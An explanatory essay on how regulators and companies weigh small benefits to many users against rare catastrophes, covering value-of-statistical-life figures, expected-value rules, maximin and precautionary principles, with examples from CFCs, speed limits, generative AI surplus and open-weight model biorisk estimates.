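# Weighing small benefits to many people against rare catastrophes when deciding whether to release a product

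## The decision and the terms needed to discuss it

For decades most spray cans of deodorant and hairspray used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are cheap, non-flammable gases, to push out their contents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that these gases would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans that used CFCs in 1978. The cans had given each buyer a little convenience, but the damage threatened everyone on Earth, including people who had never owned one.

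A *release decision* is the choice to make a product available, withhold it, withdraw it, or allow it only under conditions. Government agencies make these decisions for drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals. Companies make them for most other products, including new artificial intelligence models. The hard cases are products that give very many people a small, nearly certain benefit but also carry a small chance of disaster.

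The decision is difficult partly because the benefits show up in sales and surveys within months, while the disaster may never have happened before, so there is no record of it to study. The harm can also fall on people who never used the product. A motorcyclist accepts a risk in exchange for the ride, but these people got no benefit from the product and never agreed to the risk.

### What a small gain is worth

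A *dispersed benefit* is a small gain to each of very many people. Economists usually measure it as *consumer surplus*, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay up to $70 a year for a navigation app and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $50. If the app is free, the surplus is the full $70, even though the maker has no revenue from selling it.

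A company's accounts are therefore a poor guide to the benefit. They are also a poor guide to the harm, because a company can lose no more than what it owns, and a large enough disaster would cause other people far greater losses.

### Putting a money figure on a risk of death

Anyone who wants to set such gains against deaths in a single sum needs a money figure for deaths. *Cost-benefit analysis*, a comparison of all gains and losses in money based on what people would pay or accept for them, takes the figure from the way people treat small risks. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, has a simple worked example. Ask 100,000 people what each would pay to cut their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000, and suppose the average answer is $100. If everyone in the group got that reduction, the group would on average have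 one death fewer that year. Together its members would pay

$100 × 100,000 = $10 million.

That sum is the *value of a statistical life*, the amount of money people trade for small changes in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death.

The life is called "statistical" because nobody in the group knows whose death the money prevents. EPA warns that the figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and many people would give everything they had to do that. The agency found the term "value of a statistical life" misleading and proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, which rests on the same economics.

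Much of the evidence comes from wages rather than surveys. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005) that if workers generally earn $600 extra for facing a yearly 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the value of a statistical life is $6 million. He also sets out the objections of Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who criticize the whole method. Workers often know little about the dangers of a job and have few other jobs to choose from. Some studies found that non-union workers got little or no extra pay for bearing risk, and that Black workers got much less than white workers, which is surely no reason to protect them less. Wage studies also leave out what people would pay for the safety of their children and friends.

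One of these objections bears directly on catastrophes. Deaths at work mostly happen one or a few at a time, to people who chose the job and were paid for it. Ackerman and Heinzerling, citing the psychologist Paul Slovic, point out that most people are especially averse to risks that are unfamiliar, involuntary, irreversible or catastrophic. A figure based on ordinary workplace accidents may well be too low for a disaster with all four features. Sunstein accepts some of these objections, particularly that what people will pay depends on what they can afford, but he still defends the method, arguing that regulators with no sense of costs and benefits are guessing.

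### The figures agencies use now

Current US values are around $14 million. For risks of death in 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services uses a central estimate of $14.1 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). Its low and high estimates are $6.6 million and $21.5 million, which differ by a factor of about three. The current version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Both departments raise their values as prices and incomes rise. EPA has a default of $7.4 million in 2006 dollars and tells its analysts to update it to the year of the analysis. Inflation alone brings it to roughly $12 million today.

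Agencies generally assign the same value to protecting each person. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value for children at twice the value for adults, but it withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, the commission objected that the guidance rested on thin evidence (four survey studies, two of them from outside the United States) and that the value of protecting a person would halve on their eighteenth birthday.

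None of these agencies has abandoned the concept of the value of a statistical life, but EPA has stopped using it for the two pollutants where it mattered most. In a January 2026 economic analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits from PM2.5 and ozone". PM2.5 is fine particulate matter, which causes early deaths when people breathe it in. EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It will keep counting tons of emissions and plans to return to money values once it trusts the modeling.

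Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, answer that EPA had published ranges and sensitivity tests alongside its estimates for decades. Their abstract describes the change as an end to valuing health benefits in general, which goes further than EPA's own wording. Even the narrower change is large, because by their account preventing deaths from these two pollutants makes up most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. They also point out that EPA still reports compliance costs in dollars, though those are uncertain too. This is hard to answer, because a reader who adds up costs and benefits will treat a missing figure as zero.

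EPA has already applied the practice to a second rule. It put no money value on public health harms when it rescinded its 2024 changes to the limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, 2026). Litigation over that repeal may test the new treatment of benefits, although EPA could act on other major rules before the court decides, according to the National Law Review. The change may also be temporary. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) reports that the agency's head told members of Congress in May that a new method was on the way.

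The dispute matters for release decisions more generally because, when a product carries a small chance of catastrophe, the least certain number in the analysis is often also the largest, and leaving it out can reverse the conclusion.

### The standard example

In real cases the figures are often disputed, so it is hard to tell whether two people disagree about the facts or about the method. The *standard example* avoids this problem by using set figures. A product has 100 million users, and each of them gains $50 a year from it beyond what they pay. Each year the product also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an event that kills one million people. Each death counts as a loss of $10 million.

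| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per year | 100 million × $50 | $5 billion |
| Loss if the event happens | 1 million × $10 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 million × 1/10,000 | 100 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 trillion × 1/10,000 | $1 billion |

The numbers are fictional, and the later sections apply each method of deciding to them. The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so 100 expected deaths a year is an average over a very long run. In nearly every year the event kills nobody, and in a very rare one it kills a million people. Over fifty years on the market, the chance of the event happening is about 1 in 200.

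The $10 million is a round number, somewhat below the figures currently used. The expected loss would be $1.41 billion a year at the health department's central estimate, $660 million at its low estimate and $2.15 billion at its high estimate.

The table does not show who the million victims are. If they are all users, each user runs a 1 in a million risk of death a year. At $10 million per statistical life, that risk costs each user $10, against a gain of $50. If the event could instead strike anyone in the world with equal likelihood, the risk to each person drops to about 1 in 80 million, but people who do not use the product bear nearly 99 percent of the total risk and get nothing in return.

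The totals are identical in both versions. EPA acknowledges that a cost-benefit test ignores who wins and who loses, and that a policy passes if the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they ever do. Even hypothetical compensation is hard to apply when the losers are dead.

### Three patterns of harm

A hundred expected deaths a year can arise in very different ways, and people arguing about product safety often switch from one to another without saying so.

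Suppose a drug has a rare fatal side effect. If 100 million people use it and each has an independent 1 in a million chance of dying from it in a year, about 100 will die each year, and the number will fall between 80 and 120 in about 95% of years. The deaths begin soon after release. Doctors can report them, and a regulator can compare the count with the forecast. If the drug is more dangerous than its maker expected, withdrawing it prevents most of the later deaths.

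Persistent chemicals cause harm slowly. They break down so little that each year's sales add to what is already in the soil, the water or people's bodies, so the first years may look harmless. A ban prevents further additions but does not remove what has already built up. The CFCs in spray cans are an example, since they stay in the atmosphere for many decades.

When harm is delayed, people also dispute how much a future death should count today. Economists reduce the value of future sums by a yearly *discount rate*. Sunstein notes that at 7 percent, $1,000 in twenty years is worth about $260 now, and that US government analysts long applied the same rate to health, counting 1,000 fatal cancers twenty years away as 260. Ackerman and Heinzerling object that nobody can put lives in a bank to earn interest. The choice of rate hardly matters for a side effect that kills within the year, but it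 can determine the result for a chemical that kills people in the next generation.

The standard example of a rare catastrophe is a single event that harms many people at once, such as the failure of a large dam above a city. The product has a clean safety record until the event happens, so counting injuries beforehand gives no warning, and withdrawing the product afterward is too late to save the victims.

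Some products fit more than one pattern. An antibiotic causes allergic reactions in a few patients, one by one, and its wide use slowly breeds resistant bacteria, which might cause an epidemic that doctors cannot treat.

### Heavy tails and unknown odds

In the standard example the disaster has only one possible size, but most real hazards come in many sizes. A *heavy-tailed risk* is one where the probability of an event falls so slowly with its size that the largest events make up much or most of the expected harm. Epidemics are heavy-tailed: most outbreaks kill few people, but the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions. Human height is not, since nobody is ten times the average height. For a heavy-tailed hazard, an average taken over a quiet stretch of years will usually be too low.

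The yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 in the standard example is also an assumption. It makes the example a case of *risk*, where people can give reliable probabilities, as they can for a roulette wheel or for a common side effect after a large drug trial. *Uncertainty* is a situation in which nobody can give reliable probabilities. When an event is rare, it takes long experience to move from uncertainty to risk. Suppose a product has been on sale for twenty years without a disaster. That record is almost certain if the true chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, but it is still about 82 percent likely if the true chance is 1 in 100, which would raise the expected loss in the example from $1 billion to $100 billion a year. Sunstein, who is sympathetic to cost-benefit analysis, concedes that regulators cannot carry it out where they are unable to assign probabilities at all.

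## Adding up expected benefits and harms

The expected-value rule for a release decision is short. Release the product if its benefit is larger than the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss. With B for the yearly benefit, p for the yearly probability and L for the loss:

release if B > p × L.

Dividing B by L gives the *break-even probability*, the chance of catastrophe at which expected harm equals the benefit. In the standard example it is

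$5 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 1 in 2,000.

The chance in the example is 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who follows the rule releases the product. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $10 billion, and the same regulator would withhold the product.

A regulator using the break-even figure only needs to know whether the true probability is above or below 1 in 2,000. The regulator can also use the figure to check how much a disputed input matters. The health department's low and high values for a statistical life move the break-even probability to about 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 4,300, and 1 in 10,000 is below both. The conclusion would change only if the value of a life exceeded $50 million.

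A product that passes the test may still be worth changing before release. In the most ambitious form of cost-benefit analysis that Sunstein describes, an agency compares all the options that pass and picks the one with the largest net benefit. In the standard example, a safeguard that halved the chance of catastrophe would cut expected losses by $500 million a year, so the maker should add it if it costs less than that.

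### The case for the method

Adding up expected benefits and harms counts everyone affected. A regulator hears from bereaved families after a disaster, but never from the millions of people who went without a slightly better product because an agency refused it, since each of them lost too little to complain. The sum includes the $50 benefit each of them missed, and it counts a death the same wherever it happens.

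Defenders also insist that withholding a product can harm people, since a drug that an agency keeps off the market cannot cure anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this argument to AI that would far exceed human abilities. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. On this view, delay also leads to deaths, and he concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high probability of catastrophe.

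The method also treats the same tradeoff consistently across decisions. Sunstein cites studies in which some US regulations cost $100,000 or less for each life saved and others cost tens of millions. Moving money from the second group to the first would save more people at no extra cost. Ackerman and Heinzerling reply that these studies leave out nonfatal illness and damage to nature, and that heavy discounting shrinks the benefits of the rules that look worst. They may be right about particular rules, but their objections are corrections to how the benefits are added up.

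Perhaps the best argument for the method is that it makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them. Anyone who thinks the standard example understates the danger can raise the 1 in 10,000 figure and recalculate. Critics can't do this when a regulator merely calls a risk "unacceptable".

Cost-benefit analysis can also support strict regulation of business. The judge Richard Posner, whose book on catastrophe Sunstein reviews, used it to argue for aggressive controls on greenhouse gases. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use published estimates, many of them one philosopher's judgments, to put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1 percent. They conclude that the US government should spend much more on prevention, even if it gives no weight to future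 generations.

A more technical argument for maximizing expected value is that a government makes thousands of safety decisions, so good and bad luck will mostly cancel and the total will come out higher than under another rule. This argument works well for drug side effects but badly for an event expected once in ten thousand years. It fails completely for human extinction, because nobody would be left to benefit from later decisions.

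### Minutes for lives on US highways

Governments often accept additional deaths in exchange for small conveniences, usually without stating how much convenience justifies each death. In 1974 a federal law meant to save fuel limited speeds to 55 miles per hour in every US state. In 1987 Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstate highways, and forty states did so immediately. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone used this change to measure how much travel time the adopting states gained for each additional death.

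They isolated the change in speed that came from the new law, because drivers slow down in bad weather and on dangerous roads. In the raw data, this caution hid almost all of the link between speed and deaths. They followed rural interstates in 21 states that adopted the new limit, before and after 1987, and compared them with those in seven states that kept the old one. They also used other highways, which the law did not affect, as a check.

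According to the published abstract, the higher speed limit raised speeds by about 4 percent, or 2.5 miles per hour, and fatality rates by roughly 35 percent. The faster speed saves a little under four minutes on a 100-mile trip. Drivers together saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars, or roughly $3 million today.

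The states accepted this trade-off, so they presumably valued the time saved more than the lives lost. The $1.54 million is therefore an upper bound on the value they placed on a statistical life, and it is far below the figures federal agencies use. Using $3 million per life in the standard example would raise the break-even probability to about 1 in 600.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this number. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), reports separate results for each state, ranging from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin. Chance alone could explain that spread. Only three of the 21 estimates were statistically significant, and those three averaged $2.31 million, while all 21 averaged $1.14 million. If journals had published only the significant results, readers would have seen an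 average about twice as high. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that such selective publication inflates other published values of a statistical life.

Their interpretation also requires that legislators knew how many people would die and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. A widely circulated report from 1984 had set out the evidence, and no state went back to the lower limit, but neither fact shows that ordinary voters had weighed the deaths. The calculation also leaves out injuries and fuel. The people who saved time ran much of the risk themselves, in crashes that killed a few people at a time. The study is good evidence that a public will accept deaths in exchange for a dispersed benefit, but it provides little evidence about whether the same public would accept those deaths in a single event.

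### What chatbots are worth to their users

Researchers have measured part of the benefit of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (2026), the most recent study, estimates that US users were getting $183 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI tools in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked each user whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share of people who refused each amount to build a demand curve, from which they calculated an average value of $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplied by twelve months and about 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. The total rose further by July because of new users,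 even though the value per user fell slightly.

The average is far above what a typical user reported. Half of the users would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month, while 12 percent refused even $500. A minority of users therefore accounts for much of the total benefit, which is less widely spread than the average suggests.

The answers were also hypothetical, and people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Valuing chatbots by what people demand to give them up, and safety by what they would pay for it, therefore biases the comparison toward release. However, the $500 cap probably lowers the average. The estimate also leaves out good and bad effects on people other than the user.

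The bigger problem for a release decision is that the survey asked about all AI tools at once, while a company usually decides whether to release one new model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and they suspect that many people could easily switch. If rival products would supply 95 percent of the value when a company withheld its model, releasing the model would add about $9 billion a year instead of $183 billion. Against the $10 trillion loss in the standard example, the break-even probability would drop from about 1 in 55 to about 1 in 1,100.

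### Economic growth against extinction

Some people who build AI think it could make everyone much richer or kill everyone. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for that kind of growth.

In his first model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries some chance of killing everyone. Another year is worth it as long as

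chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth in consumption.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. He puts it at about six for an American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and average yearly consumption is around $40,000. Another year of AI brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, the expected loss is 2 × 6 = 12 percent, so society should never start. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is 6 percent, so society should go ahead until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption, when the expected loss equals the gain.

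How soon society stops the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ (gamma). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accepts a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, and well-being can never pass a fixed ceiling. People who are already comfortable would then gain little from more consumption but could still lose their lives, so society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total extinction risk of 4 percent.

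Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent. In his second model, he instead calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that would be worth taking. He assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people can expect to live 100 years. The table shows the largest acceptable risk when AI brings faster growth, unlimited consumption, or both faster growth and doubled life expectancy.

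| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify a much larger one, because people would be risking their remaining years to gain more years, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

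Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. In the model with unlimited consumption and γ at 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from about 30 to 91 percent if AI doubles life expectancy, because all the future generations would live longer too.

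These high figures assume that the only choice is between using AI now and never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait until safety research has lowered the risk, and waiting looks attractive whenever a few years of work could remove much of it. His model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than the table shows.

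Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. His main case has a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

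Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also drew them at random ten million times. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output, but it was zero in a third of the draws, typically because the risk was very small or because money did little to reduce it. He assumes the link between spending and safety rather than measuring it, so the 15.8 percent is best read as an illustration. The case for substantial spending is stronger, since the best level was at least 1 percent of output a year in about two-thirds of the draws.

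### Releasing a model that anyone can download

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt applied expected value to a more concrete decision, whether to release an *open-weight* AI model. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, alter and run it. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

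He estimates that releasing such models openly would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. At $1 million to $10 million per life, that is a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large. An estimate by Nagle and Yue, reported by MIT Sloan, supports him. They found that moving demand from closed to open models wherever it made sense would save the world's AI users about $25 billion a year.

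Greenblatt nevertheless thinks open release would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems will one day take control from humans at roughly 30 percent. Open models let independent researchers study how AI systems work, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects these two effects to reduce the risk of a takeover enough to outweigh the deaths. He calls the deaths "a large tax in blood" and does not campaign for such releases, but he thinks people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against them either. He expects open release of more capable models, such as those that could greatly speed up AI research, to be harmful on balance.

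The estimate of 100,000 deaths is shaky. Greenblatt says that open release would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points, and that COVID-19 killed around 30 million people. Multiplying those figures gives a little over 30,000 deaths. He also says that some pandemics could be far worse and that one attack might inspire others. These possibilities could account for the difference, but he does not show the calculation.

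*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models a related scenario step by step, from the number of people with the skills and the motive to the likely death toll. Righetti estimates that if AI gave many more science graduates the ability to make a virus like influenza, and helped them plan an attack, lone attackers would cause about 12,000 more deaths a year in expectation. This estimate may be closer to Greenblatt's much higher figure than it appears, because an expected-value calculation needs the average. Righetti's central estimate of 14,000 deaths in total sits in a range from 1,200 to 305,000, and the average of such a lopsided range is well above its middle.

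In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked biology and biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, the median estimate was 1.25 percent, falling to 0.4 percent with strong safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Openly released models cannot keep such safeguards, so the survey supports Greenblatt's view that closing a model can remove much of the danger.

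Laboratory evidence is less alarming. In the randomized trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), access to AI models did not help novices complete a key sequence of laboratory tasks. But few people in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and novices with AI got further through the procedures. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than today's.

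The weakest input is the benefit, because Greenblatt never estimates how much open release would reduce the risk of a takeover. A tiny reduction would be enough. He expects AI takeover and other sources to kill about 20 percent of people on average, and saving 100,000 of the eight billion people alive would only lower that figure to 19.999 percent. Nobody can measure an effect that small or be sure that it goes in the right direction. Greenblatt himself notes that open models could help outside researchers build more dangerous systems. One commenter on his post objected that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones, which will become dangerous later. Greenblatt replied that he expected use of the largest models to grow, but that there was a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. The calculation therefore does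 little to support his conclusion, though the conclusion may be right.

### Mass death, wealth and compensation

Critics doubt that a value of a statistical life drawn from small risks at work can be stretched to cover a million deaths at once. Defenders can answer that in the standard example each person *does* face a small risk, at most about 1 in a million a year if the victims are spread evenly among the users. What people pay for their own safety still leaves out much of the damage, since a million sudden deaths would also overwhelm hospitals and wreck the lives of survivors. An honest analyst would add those losses to the total, and they would have to make it five times larger to reverse the verdict. (Whether deaths in one event count for more morally is a separate question.)

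The answer becomes unreliable when each person's risk is large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1 million, which most people do not have. Jones's first paper handles this better because it compares levels of well-being instead of multiplying a fixed price by the risk.

Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Suppose the million victims would all live in a poor country, and an analyst valued each life at $1 million because people there can pay less for safety. The break-even probability in the standard example would rise to 1 in 200, although the product would be just as deadly. Using one value for everyone solves that problem, and Sunstein agrees that poor people should get protection even when they could not pay much for it. Wealth affects the benefits too, since a rich user may report a larger surplus because money means less to them. An analyst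 can correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that goes to a poor person, though people disagree about how much more. In Jones's model, poor people have more to gain from growth and would accept more risk from AI than rich people, so no single worldwide decision would suit everyone.

The people who benefit could in principle pay for the harm. A charge of $10 a year on each user would raise $1 billion, which equals the expected loss, and would still leave every user $40 ahead. But without interest, the fund would need 10,000 years to reach $10 trillion, and the disaster could come in the first year, so it makes more sense to spend the money on prevention. Defenders of the method add that people who lose from one decision will usually gain from others. This is reasonable for small financial losses, but people who die cannot gain from later decisions. Sunstein describes a more modest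 use of the method that allows for this by treating the result as a presumption, which regulators may depart from when they have a good reason, such as a large gain for poor people.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Expected value faces its hardest problem when someone suggests an even worse disaster. Suppose the product in the standard example might, by some far-fetched route, kill all eight billion people alive. At $10 million per life, the loss is $80 quadrillion and the break-even probability is 1 in 16 million a year. No safety test could show that the true chance is below that, so the decision would depend entirely on a guess about an event that almost everyone considers absurdly unlikely. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If extinction would prevent trillions of future lives, almost any product with a conceivable link to extinction fails the expected-value test.

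Enormous stakes can also justify releasing a harmful product. Someone could defend a product that kills thousands of people a year by claiming that it makes extinction very slightly less likely. Greenblatt's argument is open to this worry because the change in takeover risk may be tiny, even though the risk he has in mind is far from tiny.

Shulman and Thornley want governments to consider only what people alive today would pay for safety. They argue that the appeal to future generations "overshoots", because it would require governments to impose extreme costs on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. Their proposal stops policy from depending on trillions of hypothetical people, but the figure of 1 in 16 million already counted only people alive today.

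Another option is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Jones's model caps well-being when γ is above 1, which is why unlimited consumption does not justify unlimited risk. A similar cap on losses would stop imaginary disasters from dominating every decision, but once a disaster was bad enough, killing another billion people would hardly count.

Most of us ignore very small probabilities, which works well enough for one decision at a time, but small risks add up over many decisions. A regulator who ignored any probability below, say, 1 in a million would approve 10,000 products that each had a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of killing everyone. Together, those products would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year.

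Claims about larger disasters should require stronger evidence. Imagining a disaster a thousand times worse gives no reason to think it likely, and we should usually assign it a much lower probability. If it is more than a thousand times less likely, it adds less to the expected loss than the smaller disaster does. With heavy-tailed risks, the probability may not fall that fast as the losses grow, and the economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" describes conditions under which the expected loss is infinite.

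## Guarding against the worst case

A regulator who distrusts the probabilities can ignore them and follow *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the standard example, the worst result of releasing the product is a million deaths, and the worst result of withholding it is that 100 million people each go without $50, so the regulator withholds it. The decision would be the same if the chance of the deaths were 1 in a trillion, or if each user gained $5,000, because a million deaths would still be the worse outcome.

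Hardly anyone defends maximin for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates why with a choice between an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on how things go, and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. People who want to guard against disaster have therefore looked for rules that apply to fewer cases or don't depend only on the worst outcome.

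### Weak and strong precaution

The *precautionary principle* is a family of rules that call for protective measures before anyone has proved harm. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It bars governments from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The US ban on CFC spray cans fits this version, since it came seven years before scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

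Weak precaution does not settle the standard example, because a regulator who adds up expected benefits and harms already takes an unproven danger seriously and still releases the product. Sunstein has called the weak version trivial because everyone already complies with it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel disagrees, arguing that it rules out any decision method that leads to inaction whenever probabilities are missing. Opponents of regulation have often argued that nobody had conclusively proved the harm, which supports Steel's view. A regulator who puts no dollar value on a harm because the estimate is uncertain, as EPA now does with fine particles, arguably comes close to breaking even this mild rule.

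Strong precaution requires whoever wants to go ahead with an activity to show that it is safe. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the best-known version at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They also wanted precautions against threats to health or the environment even where some causes and effects were not fully established.

For a rare catastrophe, this is close to a ban. Going by the record alone, the maker of the standard product would need about 6,000 years without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the yearly chance of one was below the break-even level of 1 in 2,000. Proof of safety would have to come from somewhere else, such as a good understanding of how the product could fail.

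### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein rejects strong precaution because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment. Nobody can prove that leaving patients without a new drug is safe, so a regulator who applied strong precaution consistently would have to forbid both approval and delay.

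Sunstein thinks so many people find the principle useful because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so the harm a new product might do troubles them more than the good it might have done. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, to fear whatever dangers come easily to mind, and to overlook the side effects of regulation.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone holds the version he attacks, in which any risk calls for regulation. Most versions apply only to serious threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. The Wingspread statement calls for an examination of all the alternatives, "including no action". These replies are fair, but a regulator who compares the dangers on both sides has to judge how large and how likely they are, which is much of the work that cost-benefit analysis requires.

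The objection is a weak argument against withholding the standard product, because nobody dies from going without a $50 convenience, but it matters a great deal for a product that also saves lives.

### Precaution against catastrophes only

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic, and he gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, for example by treating a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths as if it were zero. Politicians delay precautions when the costs come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the worst outcomes.

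The problems of neglect and delay are reasons to calculate expected value properly and act on it. Only the lack of probabilities calls for a different rule. Without them, Sunstein suggests in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle* (2005), regulators might do best to follow maximin.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out in 2006 when this would be reasonable, building on conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's opening example. Option A leads either to $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B. Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle permits maximin when

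- nobody can give reliable probabilities,
- the people deciding care little about gains beyond what maximin secures for them, and
- the other options have outcomes they could not accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic. Otherwise anyone could block a product by inventing a catastrophe. Hopster notes that another philosopher, Henry Shue, calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". The requirement is in tension with the claim that nobody knows the probabilities, since calling a threat unrealistic is already a judgment that it is very unlikely. Both can be true if people sometimes know that a chance is negligible but can't estimate the chances that aren't negligible.

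### Small benefits and large ones

Small consumer benefits fit Gardiner's condition about gains unusually well. Gardiner's own leading example is climate change, where he thinks the costs of cutting emissions are manageable. Sunstein objects that drastic cuts would raise energy prices and push people into poverty, so nobody should care "very little" about what they would lose. That objection hardly applies to someone who has to go back to a slightly worse navigation app. (Whether $5 billion in small gains adds up to something a society should care about is a separate question.)

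The standard example also has an unacceptable outcome, but it fails the condition about probabilities because the chance of that outcome is known to be 1 in 10,000. If that number were only a guess, a regulator following Gardiner could withhold the product, while an analyst who took the guess as the best available estimate would release it. The principle therefore makes a difference here, although critics call it trivial because people should obviously avoid a catastrophe when they give up almost nothing by doing so.

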